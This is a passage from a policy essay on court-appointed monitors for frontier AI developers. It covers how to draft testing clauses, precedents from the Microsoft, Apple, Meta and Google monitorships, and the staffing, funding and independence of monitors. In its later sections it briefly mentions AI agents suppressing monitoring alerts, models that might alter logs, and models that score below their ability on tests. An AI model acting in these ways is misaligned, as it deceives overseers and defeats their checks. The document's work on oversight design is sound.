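Specific steps listed in the decree are the easiest duties to monitor, because the monitor can check whether and when the developer ran the tests and who signed the results. Such steps can also introduce practices that most frameworks lack. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, so requiring a named safety officer to sign each release might mean other companies have to create the job.

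But a monitor who only ticks off steps can miss the more important failure. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported the three-day delay and also found that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A monitor checking dates would have caught the delay but might have missed the omitted techniques, which could have made a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had seriously underestimated its models.

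The decree should specify how much effort the developer must make. Anthropic's first policy did this by reserving 1 percent of total computing power for the purpose. The company dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. A monitor could have checked whether the company met the 1 percent requirement, though the figure itself may well have been wrong.

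A threshold ties a duty to test results, but the published thresholds are mostly descriptions. METR's comparison quotes OpenAI's biology threshold, which a model meets if it gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021, and Microsoft's, which refers to "meaningful uplift". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, but without a number or a defined test, "meaningful" is hardly more useful to a monitor than "reasonable".

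Numerical thresholds are hard to choose because the science is unsettled. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that the company treated that model as "High" in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

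Both companies chose caution voluntarily. A decree could require safeguards once a model reaches a certain test score, regardless of what anyone thinks the score proves. The developer would then have a reason to keep the score down, perhaps by testing less thoroughly, or to remove the threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted them.

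A safety case handles uncertainty better, because the developer has to explain what the results mean. The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The monitor can then check each step against the evidence. Anthropic's 2026 policy moves toward safety cases by recommending that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. But Anthropic concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

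A judge could easily enforce a duty to deliver a safety case ten days before release, with the test results and any written objections from staff attached, but a requirement that the case be convincing would run into the vagueness problem in *LabMD*. The decree could instead forbid release until the monitor had accepted the case in writing. That would make compliance easy to check, but it would give the monitor a form of stop authority, which developers would probably resist. Without that authority, the safety case would be more useful for informing the monitor's report than for proving contempt, which would have to rest mostly on listed steps and numerical triggers.

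### One clause, drafted twice

Suppose the first draft of a clause on testing reads:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the Company shall conduct adequate testing for biological-weapons risks and apply appropriate safeguards.

This is the clause the monitor would least like to have in the Friday case, where staff had tested a version from before the last round of training. One monitor might call the testing adequate because the final round was short. Another might call it inadequate because any further training could change what the model can do. Both readings are defensible. A better draft would settle the point in advance (the numbers here are only illustrations):

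The decree would require the developer to run every test in Schedule A before giving access to a model to anyone outside the company or to more than 50 of its own staff. It would have to test the exact model file it planned to release. During each test, the developer would have to switch off the safeguards in Schedule B, give the model the tools listed in Schedule A, and make ten attempts at each question, which would count as solved if any attempt succeeded. At least five business days before release, it would have to give the monitor the full results and the digital fingerprint of the tested file. If the model solved 40 percent or more of the questions in any test, the developer could not release it until every safeguard in Schedule B was operating. If the developer changed the model file after testing, all of these requirements would apply again.

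A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. On Wednesday, two monitors working separately would compare the fingerprints of the tested file and the file due for release. The codes wouldn't match, so both monitors would find that the developer could not release the model on Friday, without having to judge whether the last round of training mattered.

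The clause would make the engineers wait even if they were right that the difference is trivial. A developer would probably ask for an exception for small changes. The lawyers could agree to one, but they would have to define "small", and even brief training can alter a model's behaviour.

The developer could also comply with every paragraph of the decree and still learn little about the danger its model poses. A model that refuses to answer test questions will score well below what it is capable of. Schedule A could address this by requiring a second set of tests on a version trained not to refuse. The tests will also become outdated, so the decree would need to let the developer add new ones freely but replace old ones only with the plaintiff's consent.

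Because of Rule 65(d), the safest course is to print both schedules in the decree itself. Schedule A could list each test's name, version and passing score without revealing the questions, some of which might help someone build a weapon. It could also include a fingerprint of the file that contains the questions, so the monitor could tell if anyone had swapped in easier ones.

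## How courts have monitored technology companies

Even when a clause is precise, someone has to check whether the company obeys it. American courts have used outside monitors to do this at technology companies for more than twenty years. None of these monitors oversaw the safety testing of frontier AI models, but their record is the best evidence of how such monitoring works in practice.

### The auditor in the 2026 Meta judgment

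On August 25, 2026, lawyers for the states suing Meta questioned an Instagram design director about slides he had co-written in 2023 on how the company should respond to regulation. One slide read: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it. According to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the proposed settlement at six the next morning, questioned both sides about it and entered it later that day. She worried there might be ways around the new parental controls but said she would not prolong the case "for a tweak". *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

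Section III of the settlement agreement between the states and Meta provides for an independent auditor, because a company that treats fines as a business expense can break its promises for years if nobody checks. The states and Meta select the auditor jointly, and Meta pays. Neither side can install its own candidate, though either could delay the choice. The auditor is appointed for five reports, but the decree lasts ten years, so the audits will end before Meta's duties do unless the reports come two years apart or the parties renew the arrangement.

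The auditor follows a work plan and has access to Meta's data, systems and staff, except for privileged material (mostly confidential communications with lawyers). The agreement also protects employees who talk to the auditor, which would matter at least as much at an AI developer. In the Friday case, a monitor would learn most quickly that staff had tested an old version of the model if one of them mentioned it.

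The auditor in the Meta settlement reports its findings, and the public gets a summary. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the auditor may also take concerns to the attorneys general without waiting for a report.

The auditor's authority is more limited than its access. The auditor and the committee of six attorneys general decide only whether Meta has complied. If Meta has not, the auditor can recommend a fix, but it cannot fine the company or order its engineers to change the app. Meta must write its own corrective action plan and get it approved. If Meta disputes a finding, the agreement provides a procedure for resolving the dispute. Only the judge can hold the company in contempt.

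The auditor's findings will be more reliable for some duties than for others. Meta must respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, which the auditor can check from the company's logs. Meta must not show users under 18 how many likes a post has received, which anyone can check by opening a teenager's account. Its age-detection system must be comparable to the leading commercial product and undergo outside testing every year. Comparability is harder to judge because two products can make different kinds of mistakes, but the tests will provide results to compare.

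Other duties leave the auditor with little to measure. Meta has promised to "maintain, review, and improve" its existing protections against harmful content, but an auditor who thinks an improvement was too small has no figure to compare it with. Compliance with the ban on misleading statements about safety features is similarly hard to measure, because the auditor has to judge what a parent would understand from the company's wording.

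The August announcements named no auditor, and the public record doesn't make clear whether the parties have appointed one since. The settlement took effect on August 27, and its deadlines run from that date, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Swift reported that Meta whistleblowers regard the auditor as a key part of the deal, although nobody thinks the provision is perfect. Their view is based on the settlement's text, because no audit findings have been published yet.

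### Four earlier monitorships

Older cases give a better idea of what happens after the judge signs. The table includes the new Meta auditor for comparison.

| Case | How the terms arose | Monitor | What the monitor checks or checked | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, competition | Negotiated after the company lost at trial | Three software experts and their staff | Mainly whether rivals could build products that worked with Windows | 2002 to 2011 |
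| Apple, e-book prices | Imposed after trial | A former government inspector, with an antitrust lawyer | Antitrust policies and staff training | 2013 to 2015 |
| Meta, housing advertisements | Negotiated without a trial | A consulting firm | Whether an algorithm met numerical targets | 2023 to 2026 |
| Google, search | Imposed after trial | Five experts and their staff | Data sharing, licensing and other competition duties | Six years from 2026 |
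| Meta, teenagers | Negotiated during trial | A jointly selected auditor | Time limits, age checks and other protections | Five reports |

### Building software to test Microsoft's documents

In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly over personal-computer operating systems. The Justice Department and some of the states then negotiated a decree, which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered in November 2002 in *United States v. Microsoft*. The decree provided for a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose one, and those two chose the third. The states that refused to settle wanted a special master, but Kollar-Kotelly declined to appoint one.

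The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond. It could interview employees, inspect documents, read source code and hire staff, all at Microsoft's expense. In *Designing the Technical Committee*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the committee's success to this access and to its authority to test products.

Its hardest job concerned the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with servers, for example when someone logs in to an office network. The decree required Microsoft to license these protocols to other companies so that their servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. A licence was of little use without documentation accurate enough for engineers to implement the protocols.

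Nobody could tell whether such documents were complete just by reading them, because people notice a missing step only when they need it. The committee therefore had engineers write working software from the documents and record every place where they were wrong, incomplete or unclear. The plaintiffs could then ask how many problems were open, how serious they were and how quickly Microsoft was fixing them. As Arnao and colleagues put it, the committee turned the decree's broad language into "quantifiable compliance benchmarks".

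The tests revealed so many problems that in 2006 Microsoft began to rewrite the documents and accepted a two-year extension of the licensing duty. Most of the decree was due to expire in November 2007. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended the rest of it over Microsoft's objection, finding that complete and usable documents were still not available more than five years after the licensing was supposed to start. After a further extension by agreement, the decree expired in May 2011, having lasted eight and a half years instead of the original five.

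The Microsoft decree is the most encouraging precedent for technical monitoring, because outsiders found defects that the company's own progress reports would not have revealed. Getting those defects repaired still took years, and the decree did much more to keep them under scrutiny than to speed up the repairs. Microsoft could keep selling Windows in the meantime, while rivals waiting for the documents bore much of the harm from the delay.

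The committee was independent, but its members could not speak publicly about their work or testify, and the plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence in an enforcement hearing. If the plaintiffs learned from the committee that Microsoft had probably broken the decree, they would have had to prove it some other way. This restriction probably made it easier for Microsoft's engineers to speak candidly. It would be a problem in a safety case against a frontier developer, where an emergency hearing might have to take place within two days and the plaintiff would not have time to repeat the monitor's investigation.

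### Apple's fight over fees and scope

After a trial in 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, as external monitor for two years. He was to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and training were adequate, and he did not test software. Because Bromwich was not an antitrust specialist, he brought in a lawyer who was.

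Apple and Bromwich came into conflict almost immediately. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15 percent administrative fee, and his first bill, for two weeks' work, was $138,432. Apple could easily afford this, but it objected to the rate and to his early requests to meet directors and senior executives, including some who it said had nothing to do with e-books. It accused him of conducting a roving investigation and asked the court to remove him, but Cote refused.

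In February 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, declined to suspend the monitorship but read Bromwich's task narrowly. He could assess whether Apple had a suitable compliance programme and how the company taught it to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying the antitrust laws. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to that assessment.

The same court upheld the refusal to remove Bromwich in *United States v. Apple* (2015). The judges criticised him, however, for providing a sworn statement that the government used in its dispute with Apple, since a monitor serves the court rather than one of the parties. The monitorship ended that October. The Justice Department told Cote that Apple had put a meaningful antitrust programme in place, but complained that the company had never developed a cooperative relationship with its monitor.

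Apple's policies improved, as the order intended, but the narrow reading of the order's purpose is a worrying precedent. A monitor with the same task at an AI developer could confirm that the company had a procedure for pausing a dangerous training run and had taught it to every engineer, but would have no authority to investigate if engineers then ignored a warning and continued the run.

A plaintiff could avoid this with a sentence in the decree authorising the monitor to determine whether the developer carried out each duty. It would also be sensible to settle hourly rates, a budget and a quick way to resolve billing disputes before the monitor starts. Apple might have resisted anyway, because it denied wrongdoing and was appealing the case when Cote imposed the monitor. A developer that had negotiated the terms would have less reason to fight over them, though it would still have reason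 to dispute anything they left open.

### Numerical targets for Meta's housing advertisements

The 2022 settlement over Meta's housing advertisements comes closest to monitoring an AI system. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as adults in a particular city, and Meta's algorithms then decide which of those people see the advertisement. The Justice Department alleged that this process used characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The department filed the lawsuit and the settlement on the same day in June, and a federal judge in Manhattan approved the settlement within a week.

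Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using one of its audience-selection tools and to develop a system to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it. Nobody yet knew how well such a system would work, so the parties put off setting targets. If Meta's proposal did not satisfy the Justice Department, the agreement would lapse and the lawsuit would resume.

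In January 2023, the parties agreed on targets for limiting what they called variance, the difference between the makeup of an advertisement's eligible audience and that of the people who see it. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience and 57 percent of those who see the advertisement, the variance is 7 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10 percent or less on 91.7 percent of covered advertisements for sex and on 81 percent for race and ethnicity. Meta does not ask its users their race, so its system relies on statistical estimates from information such as surnames and where people live.

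While an advertisement is running, the system compares the two audiences and adjusts how strongly the advertisement competes to be shown to particular people. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer and had to verify every four months whether the results met the targets. Meta had to provide the information Guidehouse needed, and the judge could resolve disputes about what to disclose. Court supervision was due to last until June 2026.

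The settlement changed how Meta's product worked, which is more than Apple's monitor was supposed to achieve. Meta introduced the new system for housing advertisements in the United States in January 2023 and said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The reviewer could compare the audience eligible to see each advertisement with the audience that saw it, and count how many advertisements stayed within the limit, without having to understand why the algorithm favoured one user over another.

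Those numbers still involved choices that the reviewer could not correct. Meta could meet the race target while almost a fifth of the covered advertisements exceeded the limit. The variance does not measure bias in the eligible audience, so separate restrictions on advertisers' targeting options had to address it. If the estimates of race were consistently wrong in one direction, the company and the reviewer could both calculate the variance correctly and still get a misleading answer.

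A decree for a frontier developer could follow the same sequence. The company would first agree to build a safeguard, then negotiate a measurable standard by a fixed date. If the talks failed, the lawsuit could resume. The parties would not have to choose every number before anyone had tested the safeguard. This approach would work best for measuring frequent events, such as a model refusing dangerous requests or a monitoring system catching planted violations.

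### Google's slow start

The Google committee has the widest technical task of the five monitors, and it had barely begun that work when the plaintiffs first reported to the court. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and he issued a final judgment in December 2025. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the judgment restricts Google's contracts and requires the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google must also license search results and search advertisements to those competitors. The two sides worked on the wording, but Mehta imposed the terms after a trial, and both sides have appealed.

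A five-member committee will help the plaintiffs carry out the judgment. Its members need expertise in some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. According to PYMNTS, they must not have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period. It also reports that they will have access to Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules.

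MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reported that Mehta appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on January 21, 2026. They could not begin until they had signed agreements on their services, confidentiality and indemnity, which protects them if someone sues them over their work. Negotiating these agreements took until March 30. The restrictions on Google's contracts took effect on February 3, so they were in force for about eight weeks before the committee, which was meant to help check compliance, could start work.

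The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on May 4, describes what followed in unusual detail. The three members set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and bought an internet domain. They sent Google their first invoices on April 8 and confirmed on April 28 that they had been paid. On May 1 they proposed candidates for the last two seats. They had no signed agreement on access to source code, because Google had sent the plaintiffs its first draft only on April 14 and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it.

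Some of the delay was in getting basic information from Google. The committee must have an approved security plan for handling Google's confidential material. The plaintiffs say that on April 2 they forwarded the committee's request to Google for any security standards it recommended, a list of the laws it thought applied, and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. Google said it had found the right person. A month later, despite regular reminders, it had not named that person or provided any of the information. The plaintiffs are Google's opponents, but their complaints are specific enough to check.

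Google responded quickly to one demand described in the same report. On April 27 the committee demanded documents about Google's current and recent licensing agreements, and Google produced some four days later. The committee had a clear right to the documents and knew exactly what to ask for. Most of its other difficulties arose where the parties still had to agree on how a right would work, including how much detail Google should get about the committee's expenses and planned hires.

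The judgment lasts six years partly because Mehta allowed one year for setting up the committee and its procedures. In April the plaintiffs agreed with him that competitors would probably not start receiving data and licensed results until late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027, at the earliest. The appeals were before the federal appeals court in Washington when Legaltech Monitor's *Google DOJ appeal remedies decision as US judge hires technical committee* (2026) appeared in March. Arnao and colleagues noted that neither side had asked to pause the preparatory work during the appeals.

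The committee mostly advises. For example, the plaintiffs consult it before deciding which privacy safeguards Google must apply to the shared data, and Google then has six months to implement them. The plaintiffs also approve the committee's annual budget and its hires, although Google pays. This makes it harder for Google to underfund its monitor, but the committee depends on the government's willingness to pursue the case. A safety monitor in the same position would lose influence if a new attorney general took less interest in AI.

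Arnao and colleagues recommend that the committee operate like a small technical organisation with a predictable annual budget. They want it to test Google's methods of compliance before anyone formally adopts them, and to treat any dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a presumptive problem. They also warn that Google has reason to exploit unclear procedures and to choose designs that satisfy the text but work badly. One contributor works for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and another for an advertising company affected by the case, so they are not neutral. But their warning is consistent with what happened at Microsoft, where the documents existed for years before anyone could rely on them.

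In a case against a frontier developer, the parties should finish the monitor's contract, confidentiality terms and source-code agreement before the judge enters the decree. The plaintiff has the most bargaining power then, because the company still wants the lawsuit to end. A year of preparation may be tolerable in a search case, but an AI developer could train and release several models in that time.

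### From measurable failures to rare disasters

All of these monitors had evidence they could examine. Microsoft's monitor could check whether the company's documents contained enough information for an engineer to write working software. Meta's monitor had a steady supply of housing advertisement audiences to compare, and even Apple's monitor could read the training materials. When one of these companies fell short, people could usually see the failure and order the company to fix it.

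The worst outcomes a frontier-safety decree would try to prevent may never have happened before. A monitor can't count biological attacks the way Guidehouse could count advertisements, and a period without an attack is weak evidence that the developer is being careful. Suppose each of a developer's releases independently carried a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. That risk would be appalling, yet the developer would have about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of getting through 20 releases without a disaster. It would take about 300 releases without one to rule out a 1 percent risk with 95 percent confidence from the record alone.

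The monitor would therefore have to check indirect measures of the danger, such as a model's score on a biology test or the proportion of attacks that a safeguard blocks. Using methods from the earlier cases, a monitor could rerun a sample of the developer's tests, or plant violations to see whether internal monitoring catches them. But someone would still have to estimate how likely a model with a given score is to contribute to a catastrophe. No court in the cases described here had a monitor make that kind of estimate.

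The Microsoft committee's method comes closest to what is needed, because its engineers tried to use the product instead of relying on the company's description of it. A safety monitor's team could try to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards switched on. If the team succeeded, that would show the safeguards were inadequate, much as the committee's engineers showed that a document was incomplete when they couldn't build from it. If the team failed, the safeguards might be sound, but they might also fail against attackers with more skill or time.

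AI systems can also interfere with a monitor's checks. OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, a risk the committee did not face when testing Microsoft's protocol documents. Meta's auditor might reasonably rely on the company's logs to check response times, but a monitor of an AI developer would first have to establish that the models being monitored could not alter the logs.

The earlier decrees also left more room for mistakes. Kollar-Kotelly could give Microsoft another few years to correct its documents, and Meta's targets allowed for some advertisements outside the limit. An AI developer can correct a flawed test before releasing a model, but it may be unable to retrieve the model once someone has copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A monitor would have to report its findings while the developer could still act on them, and would need enough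 expertise to defend them against the engineers who built the model.

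## Who could serve as monitor

No profession trains people for every part of this job. Apple's monitor was a former government inspector, and Microsoft's were software experts. All of them had narrower tasks than a monitor at a frontier developer would have. A team checking compliance with a safety decree would need at least six kinds of skill.

| Skill | What the monitor would use it for |
|---|---|
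| Testing model capabilities | Rerunning the developer's tests and judging whether its staff drew out everything the model can do |
| Understanding training | Telling whether a late change to a model matters, and finding problems before the model is finished |
| Information security | Checking that no person or model has altered the logs, and protecting the secrets the monitor holds |
| Biology and cyberattack expertise | Judging whether a model's answers would help a real attacker |
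| Audit method | Choosing samples, tracing claims back to records and keeping evidence that others can check |
| Law | Matching findings to the decree's terms and preparing them for a judge |

Outsiders already do some of the technical work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answered any request. The experts scored how much its guidance would help a novice and an expert like themselves.

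Expertise in training models is harder to find outside the developers. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations besides the major labs have the necessary equipment and expertise. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change its procedure, but a monitor who can't repeat an experiment has to trust the developer's records of it.

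A monitor who could only test finished models would also miss some of the worst problems. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

A monitor would also need to protect its own systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A monitor holding a developer's unreleased test results would be a more attractive target.

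### A lawyer with experts, or experts with a lawyer

A judge might appoint a former prosecutor, who would then hire technical experts. A good prosecutor can question a reluctant witness and write a finding that survives cross-examination, but may not know which technical questions to ask. In the Friday case, the prosecutor might ask whether staff had completed the biology tests, receive signed records showing that they had, and never ask which version they tested. Experts who work by the hour tend to answer only the questions they are asked. If one of them disagreed with the developer's engineers, the prosecutor would have little basis for deciding who was right.

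A technical body would be more likely to notice the old version, but might struggle to prove what it noticed. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Reporting that uncertainty is honest research, but a finding of contempt needs firmer evidence. Researchers might also pursue the most interesting risk instead of the duties in the decree, or resolve a problem informally with the engineers and leave no record.

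METR was once reluctant to call itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's priority was the science of evaluation and that nobody should treat its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. Its work in 2026 comes much closer to auditing, but running good experiments takes different skills from documenting a breach.

The technical body is probably the better starting point, because a court can find experienced litigators far more easily than people who understand frontier training. It should include a lawyer from the start, with authority over how the team records evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks the full range of skills. A decree could appoint a technical organisation jointly with an audit or law firm, as long as it specified who signs the findings.

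### The supply of qualified people

There may not be enough people to staff many such teams. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one." Business Insider reported that METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000 (relayed in Chinese by 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she wanted a team many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find the people.

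METR's fundraising supports her account. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, but the developers can still pay staff more. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's wage costs above $100,000 per employee per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That is a company-wide cost, not a salary offer, but it suggests how much pay a monitor's recruits could be giving up.

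The evaluator programmes of 2026 are small. Anthropic agreed to take six METR staff, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The full number is somewhat higher than these twelve, because OpenAI's programme also includes METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

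Small teams can still find serious problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later carried out an exercise at OpenAI with a similar result.

A decree would need people for much longer than these assessments do. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Apollo's pilot will take at most two person-years. A ten-person monitoring team would use 50 person-years over a five-year decree. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and the six who worked on the Anthropic assessment amount to about a quarter of that group.

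New laws could increase the competition for these people. Irwin reports that Illinois passed an auditing requirement in July, and that a Massachusetts bill would require annual compliance audits and independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Two members of Congress are drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private capacity grows, but a court that needed a monitor to oversee a decree could not wait for that growth.

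### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to admit outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was not independent, had too few staff and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

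Gyges considered independence the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models, which Gyges thought were worth millions of dollars.

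The argument about METR's donors is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation METR split off from, and METR later received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient had also funded. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had meant this money for METR but admitted having no proof.

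METR itself confirms some of the facts. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction, but that it uses "significant free tokens". Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. The disagreement is mostly about whether disclosure is enough. The outside review of METR's conflicts that Gyges suggested would help settle this.

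METR does not appear to have answered Gyges directly, but its later work is relevant. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would probably have written a gentler report. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, and neither conclusion threatened to stop a valuable release.

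### What a court appointment would change

Independence has several parts, and a judge can protect some of them better than others.

| Source of pressure | Example from 2026 | Effect of a court appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Anthropic could end METR's arrangement | Largely cured, if only the judge can remove the monitor |
| Money | Developers give evaluators free tokens | Reduced, if the judge controls the budget |
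| Equity | An evaluator, or its donors, may own shares in a developer | None, unless the decree restricts holdings |
| Future employment | Developers can outbid evaluators for staff | None, unless the decree requires a waiting period |
| Social ties | METR shares a research centre with lab employees | Almost none |
| Continued access | Evaluators need new models for their other research | Protected only for the monitor's work under the decree |

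Gyges ranked METR's lack of real regulatory authority as the least important objection. A court could do more about this objection than about the others, because only a judge, not the developer, could remove the monitor.

Apollo's experience at OpenAI shows how useful that protection could be. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work, but a court monitor could also ask the judge to decide what the agreement covered.

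A judge would find it harder to protect a monitor's other relationships with the company. METR tests models before release by agreement with their developers and uses free tokens in its own research. A developer that disliked METR's findings as monitor could comply with the decree but end these other arrangements. The decree could forbid retaliation, but the developer could give many innocent explanations for ending a voluntary partnership. It would be simpler for the monitor to give up its other work with that developer while the decree lasts, although METR might refuse the job if that meant losing access to the newest models.

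A judge has to choose from the experts who already exist. The court could find biologists and security specialists with no connection to the AI labs, but people who understand frontier training have often learned it at one. If the judge excluded everyone with friends at the developer, the monitor might be independent but unable to tell whether the last round of training mattered.

### Choosing the monitor

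If the two sides choose the monitor jointly, as the states and Meta agreed to do, neither can easily dismiss the monitor as the other's ally. But each can reject candidates it expects to be demanding, and a developer that benefits from delay can prolong the selection. Microsoft's decree avoided this risk because the two sides never had to agree on a candidate.

A government plaintiff could choose a monitor faster if it chose alone, and the developer could not veto its choice. But a new attorney general might prefer someone more lenient, and the developer could more plausibly call an unfavourable report political. Having the judge choose looks fairest, though most judges know little about who is good at testing AI models and would depend on the names the parties submit.

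A sensible compromise would be for the plaintiff to propose several teams by a fixed date, the developer to file specific objections, and the judge to choose. The developer should be able to object that a candidate is a security risk, but it shouldn't rule on its own objections. OpenAI has that power in its pilot with Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

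### Paying the monitor

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments. OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but the hope of another contract may still influence an assessor.

A long monitorship could not rely on donations, and donors have little reason to pay for a developer's compliance. The developer could instead pay each year's budget into a fund that the court controls. Rule 53 already allows judges to pay special masters from such a fund. The judge would approve payments to the monitor, and the developer could dispute a bill without cutting off the monitoring team's wages. The fund should also cover computing at a stated price, so the monitor would not depend on donated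 tokens.

A fund would not settle the size of the budget. A developer unable to withhold payment would have more reason to argue for a small budget at the start, so the decree should set a minimum and let the monitor ask the judge for more. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an interest in a larger market for audits, but also in being able to criticise the companies they assess.

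### Conflict disclosures and waiting periods

Rule 53 also sets a conflict-of-interest standard. A special master must file a sworn disclosure and meet the same test as a federal judge. A judge cannot hear a case involving a company in which the judge or the judge's spouse owns even one share. The test also disqualifies anyone whose impartiality a reasonable person might question, which could exclude some researchers with close friends at the developer. With the judge's approval, the parties can waive a conflict. A decree can also create a monitor outside Rule 53, but it would then need to include this standard in its text.

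Evaluators have also proposed independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on what the evaluators find. Goodfire's position shows why other business is a concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down. He thought Goodfire's assessment looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

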